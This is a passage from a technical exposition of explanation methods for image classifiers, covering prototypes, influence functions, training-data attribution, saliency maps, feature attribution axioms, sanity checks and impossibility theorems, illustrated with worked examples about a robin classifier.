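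The first term penalises prototypes that are close to each other, and the middle term rewards prototypes that are close to the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a search that starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever item lowers the total most.

Suppose there are ten robin photographs, six taken at feeders, three in woods and one in snow, and the kernel is 1 for two photographs with the same setting and 0 otherwise. A feeder photograph alone gives a discrepancy of 0.26 and a woodland photograph alone gives 0.86, so the search picks a feeder photograph first. Adding a woodland photograph reduces the discrepancy to 0.06. Adding a second feeder photograph reduces it to about 0.016, because two feeder photographs and one woodland photograph come close to the proportions in the data, even with the snow photograph left out.

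That omission is the reason for criticisms, which are items that the prototypes represent badly. MMD-critic finds them with a witness function:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

A value far from zero means that images like $x$ are more common, or less common, in the data than among the prototypes. In the example it is 0.1 for the snow photograph, about −0.07 for the feeders and −0.03 for the woods, so the snow photograph becomes the criticism. (The full method also makes sure that the criticisms differ from one another.)

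Neither algorithm needs a classifier. Poché and colleagues call this use of prototypes data-centric, and they note in their survey that most methods choose prototypes without using the model. Such prototypes show what the photographs labelled "robin" look like, which may be quite different from what the classifier has learned. To make them explain the classifier, someone has to run the algorithm on the images that the classifier labels "robin", preferably with a kernel based on the classifier's activations.

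This difference is easy to miss. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows MMD-critic's results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Many of the criticisms for aeroplanes have a white background, and the survey concludes from this that most planes in the collection are in the sky. That is a reasonable conclusion about the collection, but the survey also says in the caption that the sky is important for the plane. If this means important to a classifier, the pictures can't support it, because a classifier trained on them could have learned to use the sky or to ignore it.

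### Top-activating examples

To explain a unit $u$, the simplest rule is to run the network on every image in a dataset $D$ and keep the image with the highest activation $a_u(x)$, or the best nine or so:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in D} a_u(x)$$

A channel has one activation for every position in the image, so researchers must choose how to combine these into one number. The maximum favours images with a strong response in one small spot, while the average favours patterns that fill the frame. The top images also depend on the dataset. If it contains no feeders, the top images for a feeder unit will show whatever else activates it most, perhaps lanterns or glass jars.

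Showing the whole image can hide what the unit responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 units that were found by sparse autoencoders across all the layers of three vision transformers and then interpreted by hand. Units in the early layers seemed uninterpretable at first but made sense once the researchers looked at single patches. One of them responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner lines up with the grid that divides the image into patches, which would be very hard to work out from nine whole photographs. The researchers found units much easier to interpret when the display also included the most active patch and the class.

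In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated units as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not. Both groups rated the autoencoder's units as more interpretable than the network's own neurons in every layer. People gave these ratings based on whether they thought they saw a pattern, and they could be wrong about what it was. Someone who looked at the top images for a feeder unit, for example, could confidently answer "small birds". Units in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, which people don't normally look for in a photograph.

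### Images that shaped the model

A training photograph can affect a network's answer even if the network does not treat it as similar to the input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training item had been missing. Removing the item and retraining would show this directly, but it takes a full training run for each item. They instead estimated the change using influence functions, a technique from statistics.

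Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over the $n$ training items, where the loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on item $z$. Now give one item a little extra importance, $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

If the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, the best weights move at the rate

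$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon = 0} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the change of weights that would raise the loss on $z$ fastest. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data hold the weights in place, and one item can't move them much. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on a test item should change by about

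$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

If the result is positive, the model would do worse on the test item without $z$, which means that $z$ was helpful.

This score can rank images very differently from a measure of similarity. It gives more weight to items the model still gets wrong, and to items that push the weights in directions few others do. In a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, Koh and Liang found that many training sevens made the model worse at classifying another seven. They also trained the final layer of an Inception network on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. Some of the images that most helped it recognise one fish were dogs, which the model represented very differently from the fish.

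The dog photographs seem less strange when compared with how people learn. A child who calls a sparrow a robin and is corrected learns something about robins from the sparrow. The sparrow partly explains why she later recognises robins so well, but it would be a poor example of a robin. Similarly, the dog photographs helped cause the network's answer, but they need not have any feature that the fish photograph exemplifies.

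Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, seems mistaken in treating influential images as another way to identify typical members of a class. When Bacha and George tried influence functions on photographs, the images ranked most influential were often outliers or had a high loss. They cite earlier reports that such images, including mislabelled ones, tend to rank highly for many unrelated test items. These images may well have affected the model, but a user who assumes they are typical of their class will be misled.

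Even when an influential training image looks like the test image, people may be unable to see the feature that makes it influential. Koh and Liang altered individual training images of dogs and fish too slightly for people to notice, then retrained the model's final layer. They targeted each of 591 correctly classified test images separately, and in 335 cases altering one training image was enough to reverse the model's answer.

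In other cases the influential items have an obvious feature in common. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a set of diabetic patients, leaving only four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a model on this data to predict which patients would return, and it made mistakes on many other children. For one of these mistakes, those four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, and a person reading their records could see that all four were children.

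### One training point and one prediction

Bacha and George give a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model predicts a number from two inputs, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the true answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The second input is zero in every training point except $(0, c)$, which has the label $c$. Ridge regression fits the weights by minimising half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, that keeps the weights small.

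Take $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. Only the exceptional point contains any information about $w_2$, so $w_2$ minimises $\frac{1}{2}(2w_2 - 2)^2 + \frac{1}{2}w_2^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w_2 = 4$, and so $w_2 = 0.8$. For the test point $(0, 3)$ the model predicts $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. (The true answer is 3, and the penalty accounts for the shortfall.)

The prediction of a ridge regression is also a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, so it is possible to calculate how much each point contributes. In this case

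$$\alpha_i = \frac{t}{c^2 + \lambda}\, x_{i2},$$

where $t = 3$ is the second input of the test point and $x_{i2}$ is that of training point $i$. For every point on the first axis this is zero. For $(0, 2)$ it is $\frac{3}{5} \times 2 = 1.2$, and multiplying by the label 2 gives 2.4, the whole prediction.

Here the responsible point is also fairly close to the test point, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If the test point were $(0, 0.5)$ and one of the points on the first axis were $(0.1, 0)$, that point would be nearer than $(0, 2)$ but would still contribute nothing. A method that retrieved the nearest neighbour would then show the user an item that had no effect on the answer.

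The case also shows a weakness in Koh and Liang's estimate. Without the point $(0, 2)$, the penalty would push $w_2$ to zero and the prediction would fall from 2.4 to 0. The influence formula extends the slope at the trained weights in a straight line, which gives a fall of only 0.48. The model meets all the assumptions of the theory, but the slope is accurate only for small changes, and removing the only source of information about $w_2$ is a large change.

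### A cheaper score that returns look-alikes

Large networks have too many weights for anyone to invert the Hessian exactly. Gradient cosine similarity, or grad-cos, leaves it out. It starts from the idea that if the network took a small step to reduce its loss on a training image, the same step might raise or lower its loss on the test image. The effect depends on the angle between the two gradients:

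$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) \rVert \; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \rVert}$$

A grad-cos score near 1 means that training on one image lowers the loss on the other, and a negative score means that it raises the loss. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps images with a high loss from ranking first for every test image. Bacha and George found that grad-cos returned images that resembled the test image, while influence functions returned outliers.

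They count this in its favour and cite tests by Hanawa and colleagues in which grad-cos did best among the methods compared. Two of those tests require the top training image to belong to the same class or subclass as the test image. This is reasonable for an explanation by similarity, but it assumes too much as a test of influence, because a method would fail if it correctly reported that an image of a dog was the most helpful for recognising a fish.

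Look-alikes are also easy to find without studying the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares ways of tracing the output of image generators back to their training data. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method retrieved skateboarding scenes, including methods that only compared how images look and never used the generator. Those methods were relatively poor at finding images whose removal changed the generator's output. Retrieving similar pictures is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the training images that influenced the output.

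Grad-cos scores can still give accurate information about a network, since its gradients depend on its weights. But they describe how the trained network would respond to one more training step on an image. They don't establish which images shaped the network during training, which researchers can check only by retraining it.

### How well the estimates match retraining

In Koh and Liang's own checks, the predicted changes closely matched the real ones for a simple model of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network, the correlation between the two was 0.86 over the 100 most influential items. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

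*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also varied with the training settings and the choice of test image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) revisited these experiments and examined how researchers validated the estimates.

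*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) raised a more basic doubt. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks rarely get there, and their loss has many dips and ridges, so researchers add a correction to make the Hessian invertible. Bae and colleagues showed that the corrected formula comes closer to estimating how the trained weights would shift if the item's loss changed while the model's other outputs stayed much the same. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the item. Poor agreement with retraining may therefore mean that the formula estimates something else, which doesn't help a user who wanted to know about retraining.

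Chance makes the comparison harder still. Two networks trained on the same photographs will differ if their starting weights or the order of the images differ. Write $f$ for the loss on a test image after retraining and $\hat f$ for the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the average error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

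No method can reduce the second part, because it comes from chance, not from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom instead removed it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They ask how this particular network would have turned out with different data.

MAGIC calculates the influence of each training item exactly. It works backwards through the whole training run with the chain rule, adding up how the item affected the final weights at each step. The test was to repeatedly remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the order of the actual losses with the predicted order. For a ResNet-9 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

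In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten image classifiers. The average correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The language results cover only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, which here used 2,048 pieces of text. They do not show that anyone can trace an answer to the much larger body of text that such a model learned from first.

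These very good results overturn the view that influence in deep networks is too unstable to estimate. However, MAGIC needs a separate backward run for each prediction, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on the result, and researchers often have to adjust the training procedure to achieve that. Chen and colleagues saved time by running blends of many predictions together. With 100 runs for 500 predictions, their best method reached 0.45 on images and 0.55 on text, so estimates that use fewer runs remain rough. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a scheme whose error can be made arbitrarily small, provided that training has a property Gunn calls stability. So far he has tested that assumption only in a few experiments on a tiny language model.

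A high correlation in this test is also weaker evidence for a user than it may seem. One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, so the test checks whether the scores add up correctly over hundreds of images chosen at random, whereas a user sees only the top five. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies the adding of scores as a product of the approximation, since the effects of actual retraining do not simply add up. For example, if the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of a robin in snow, removing either has almost no effect because the other remains, so both get low scores even though removing both might change the answer.

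The examples can also be hard to interpret even when the estimates are good. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on language models and found that the top examples were mostly relevant but often lacked the property under study.

### What a whole photograph leaves open

A photograph of a robin on a branch beside a feeder doesn't show whether the robin, the branch or the feeder mattered, whichever rule retrieved it. Mann therefore classes retrieved examples as samples, though she accepts that they may work well enough in many cases. She thinks that their scope, at least, is fairly clear, because they all stand for typical members of a class. This is true of prototypes, but not of nearest neighbours, which stand for a small region around one input, or of top-activating images, which are extreme by design.

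Showing more photographs helps the viewer rule features out. If a feature is unrelated to the selection and appears in a proportion $p$ of the images, the chance that it appears in all $k$ retrieved images is $p^k$. For example, if branches appear in 40% of the photographs, they will appear in all five retrieved photographs by chance about 1% of the time, so a viewer who sees branches in all five has reason to suspect that they matter. The method is much weaker for common features. A lawn that appears in 90% of garden photographs will appear in all nine retrieved photographs about 39% of the time, even if the classifier does not use it.

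More photographs can't separate features that always occur together, and they can lead a viewer to dismiss a feature too soon. Mann mentions that a robin's upper parts may be grey, olive or brown, which takes three examples to show. A viewer who sees three different colours might conclude that colour is irrelevant, even if the classifier accepts only those three. Similarly, if only four of nine photographs contain a feeder, the feeder may be part of the background, or it may be a second cue that the classifier can use without the first.

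Contrasts can help with both problems. A counterfactual example is the nearest image that gets a different label, and a semi-factual is a distant image that still gets the same one. With $c(x)$ for the classifier's label, Poché and colleagues define them as

$$\text{CF}(x) = \arg\min_{x' \in D,\; c(x') \ne c(x)} d(x, x'), \qquad \text{SF}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in D,\; c(x') = c(x)} d(x, x').$$

For a robin at a feeder, the counterfactual might be a sparrow at a similar feeder that the classifier labels "sparrow". This shows that a feeder isn't always enough for the classifier to label an image "robin". The semi-factual might be a robin in a snowy wood that the classifier still labels "robin", which shows that it doesn't need a feeder or a lawn to give that label. The available data limit both comparisons. The sparrow image also differs from the robin image in pose, light and background plants,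 and any of these might have changed the label. Retrieval can't supply an image of an empty feeder if the collection has none.

Criticisms are similarly useful because they show the viewer where the usual pattern breaks down. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *SAMOSA* (2025), people classified items most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. But to learn about a classifier, the viewer also needs to see the classifier's label for each criticism. A photograph of a robin in the snow without a feeder is unusual, but she learns about the classifier from it only when she sees how the classifier labelled it, for example as a sparrow.

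## Saliency maps and other feature attributions

When a network classifies a photograph of a robin beside a feeder, a feature attribution is meant to show whether the bird or the feeder raised the robin score. It gives each part of the photograph a number for its contribution, and a saliency map displays these numbers as colours. The main methods define "contribution" differently, so they measure different things.

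### Small changes and large ones

The simplest attribution is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the class score of an image $x$ and $x_i$ is one of its pixel values, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

is the rate at which the score would change if someone altered that value slightly and left the rest of the image alone. Several other methods start from the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less speckled. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each neuron as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a coarse map.

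The gradient has a blind spot, because a score can depend on a feature and still not respond to small changes in it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. If $x$ were the amount of red in a robin's breast, a gradient map would leave the breast blank at that point, even though removing all the red would lower the score to 0.

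Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore $\frac{1}{2}$, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. In general, the attributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness.

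Both numbers are correct. The gradient of 0 means a slightly paler breast would get the same score, and the integrated gradient of 1 means the red accounts for the entire difference in score between this image and one without red.

### Hiding parts of the image

Other methods don't need gradients. Occlusion covers one part of the image, usually with a grey or blurred patch, and records how far the score falls. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times. If $z$ is a random mask, with $z_i = 1$ where pixel $i$ stays visible and 0 where it doesn't, then each pixel receives the average score of the masked images that still show it:

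$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(z \odot x) \mid z_i = 1 \,\big]$$

Hiding one part at a time works badly when one feature can replace another. Suppose a classifier gives a robin score of 1 to any photograph that shows a reddish breast or a feeder, and one photograph shows both. Covering either one leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives both an attribution of 0, although the robin score depends entirely on them.

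Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit in such cases. Let $v(A)$ be the score when only the features in the set $A$ are visible, and let $d$ be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d - |A| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. This is the average amount by which the score rises when feature $i$ appears, if the features appear one by one in random order. In the robin photograph, whichever of the two features appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets $\frac{1}{2}$. An exact calculation needs the score for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is impossible for the pixels of an image. SHAP, the most widely used implementation, therefore estimates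 the values from a sample of sets and often hides whole blocks of pixels together.

The table compares four methods on the function above, on "breast or feeder", and on "breast and feeder", all with a baseline of 0. For the gradients, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ represents "or" and $x_1x_2$ represents "and".

| Method | $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$ | "Or", both present | "And", both present |
|---|---|---|---|
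| Gradient | 0 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | ½ each | ½ each |
| Removing one feature | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½ each | ½ each |

A user who sees a credit of ½ for each of two features can't tell whether the classifier needs both features or whether either one is enough. Removing one feature at a time distinguishes the two cases, but the credits then don't add up to the classifier's score of 1. They total 2 if it needs both features and 0 if either one is enough.

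Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and determines the output all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

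"Or" cases also occur in real photographs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when everything else was blurred or blank. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. One photograph of a goldfinch had three different regions that each produced a confident "goldfinch". In the paper's breakdown by image, 11% to 18% of images had at least two sets with no patch in common, depending on the search method, but the averages it reports are too high to fit that breakdown, so it is unclear how common this is. A single map can't show that one region would have been enough without another. Shitole and colleagues instead drew a diagram showing several sufficient regions and how the confidence fell as patches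 were removed. People who saw it were better than people who saw ordinary saliency maps at judging which of two partly covered images the classifier would be more confident about.

### What counts as absent

Integrated gradients and the methods that hide parts of the image need some way to represent a missing feature, and the choice can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey show this with the "and" function $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients give each feature ½ from a baseline of $(0, 0)$, but give 0 to the first and 1 to the second from a baseline of $(1, 0)$. Similarly, if the baseline already contains the robin's breast, the feeder gets all the credit.

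With the usual black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever a photograph is black, so the pixels in a robin's black eye get zero attribution however much the classifier relies on them. When occlusion covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

Such difficulties led Sundararajan and colleagues to judge attribution methods by axioms. They had found that experiments couldn't show whether a strange result came from the altered images, a badly behaved network or a bad attribution method. Under one of their axioms, sensitivity, a feature must receive some credit if an image and its baseline differ only in that feature and get different scores. The gradient breaks this rule in the example above. Another axiom requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they give the same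 output for every input, even if they are built differently.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets a natural set of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. But how persuasive such proofs are depends on their axioms, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects two common ones, completeness and sensitivity, as too restrictive. It keeps only linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of models to be the sum of their attributions. It starts from indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside, because it is easier to agree on the right explanation of such a simple model. It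 then adds up these explanations to explain a continuous model.

In practice, the choice of method matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers publish the baseline and other choices along with the map. A reader could then see that two conflicting maps used different baselines, but would still have to decide which comparison mattered to them.

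### Where, not what

The photograph underneath a saliency map has the features that the classifier used and can exemplify them. The colours only show the reader where to look, like the arrows in Peterson's field guides. Some methods instead black out the unimportant areas or print the map beside the photograph, for the same purpose.

Mann points out that a saliency map marks a region without naming the feature in it, whereas an arrow in a field guide usually comes with a caption such as "reddish breast". If the map highlights the breast, the model could be responding to its colour, its feathery texture, its rounded outline or its border with the pale belly. To find out which, the user would have to change one of these while keeping the others the same, for instance by turning the breast grey, and see whether the score fell.

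Saliency maps often omit information that the methods provide. A gradient has a separate value for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and the sign of each value indicates whether slightly more of that colour would raise or lower the score. Many maps merge the three values and drop the signs. Keeping the separate values and signs would help a user who wanted to understand the role of colour, but not that of shape, which depends on many pixels together.

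Some features have no location for a saliency map to mark. Suppose most of the robin photographs in the training data were taken on dull winter days, and the classifier learned to give dim images a higher robin score. Dimness is a property of the whole photograph, so highlighting one area could not show it. Mann makes this point about brightness and contrast, citing a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

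Mann also doubts that saliency maps can explain a whole class, because each map covers only one input. Methods such as Anchors, however, try to extend what they mark in one image to other images.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

The location a saliency map highlights is useful only if it depends on what the network has learned. A method could highlight a robin's breast just by tracing the outlines in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests to detect methods that do this.

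In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the first layer, to destroy what it had learned. At each step they compared the map with the original. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look the same as those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how images relate to their correct labels.

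Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the first test, even when every weight was random. Maps that combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM hardly changed either. In the second test, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still highlighted most of each digit, and a viewer could easily accept them.

In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the original and new signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the values did depend on the network even though the map looked as if they didn't. The bird's outline shows through even if the gradients are noise, because the method multiplies them by $(x_i - x'_i)$,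 which is the image itself when the baseline is black.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network. They explained the resemblance for a tiny network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel affects nine results, and its gradient depends only on which of the nine are positive. The pattern of positive results is the same throughout a plain area and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore shows edges even though the network has learned nothing.

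### Is the test itself reliable?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the first test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit, as a trained one should. Their saliency maps would then be alike, and both could be correct. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, may have the same effect.

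They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something prominent. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. It also passed a similar test using digits with an added shape, where the network had to identify either the digit or the shape.

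This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always insensitive to the network. It doesn't help much with ordinary photographs of one bird, where the map would look the same whether or not the network had learned anything. The evidence also consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, and Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging maps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attack the test from two other directions. The first concerns how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

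$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and printed noise would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they do so well.

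Their second objection is that replacing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent the network. If the lower layers don't respond to the lawn, nothing built on top of them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lawn blank before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are random. If one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the class scores before and after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated.

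Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers. They replaced the 30 regions that each map rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards from layer to layer, had done worse than the gradient and integrated gradients under randomisation, but they did much better on this test. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their point about noise holds whichever method benefits. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights, and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

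Researchers still run the test, though more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complement to others. Results from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on a medical-image classifier, confirm that the choice of measure can determine whether a method passes. After the researchers randomised all the weights, the classifier's built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests almost no change, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is misleading for maps with only positive values. For example, the maps $(1.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.1)$ rank their two patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

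With these precautions, the test can still reveal a problem that other checks miss. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a classifier of crop diseases, comparing maps by rank correlation on 40 images from the apple classes. When only the final classifying layer was randomised, the correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the next block was randomised too, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomisation went deeper. SmoothGrad had pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, which would normally count in its favour. The randomisation result suggests that it found many of these spots because they stand out in the image, with little influence from the classifier's training.

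### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby images

A map that depends on the network in the right way may still not support the conclusions people draw from it. Someone who sees a high positive attribution for the redness of a robin's breast will probably infer that a redder breast would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than a guess for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

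The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get from its own function alone.
2. The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. A black image normally meets this condition.
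3. The possible models are varied enough to include any behaviour near the image that the user wants to distinguish, combined with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "more red raises the score" and "more red lowers it". She applies some rule to the attribution. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right among all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that, for every possible rule,

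$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A case with one feature shows why. Let $r$ be the redness of the breast, with $r = 0.8$ in the photograph and $r = 0$ in the baseline. Model A has the score $1.25r$, which reaches 1 at $r = 0.8$. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.5 at $r = 0.6$, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at $r = 0.8$. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score for the photograph minus the score for the baseline, so it is 1 for both models. But a little more red would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B. The proof generalises this construction by showing that, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, there is a model that has both.

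The same argument applies to attributions of zero. A score could rise and then fall back to its starting value on the way to the photograph, which would give an attribution of zero even though the score was changing fast at the photograph. So an auditor can't safely conclude from a zero attribution that a classifier doesn't use a watermark.

The guarantee fails because some models in the family are like model B, but the theorem doesn't establish how many trained networks are. For one family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time under the conditions they set. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance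 at identifying the direction of a change and whether the feature mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image results may understate how well saliency maps work in practice, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at whole regions.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a method that has both completeness and linearity. Integrated gradients and SHAP are two such methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates the theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

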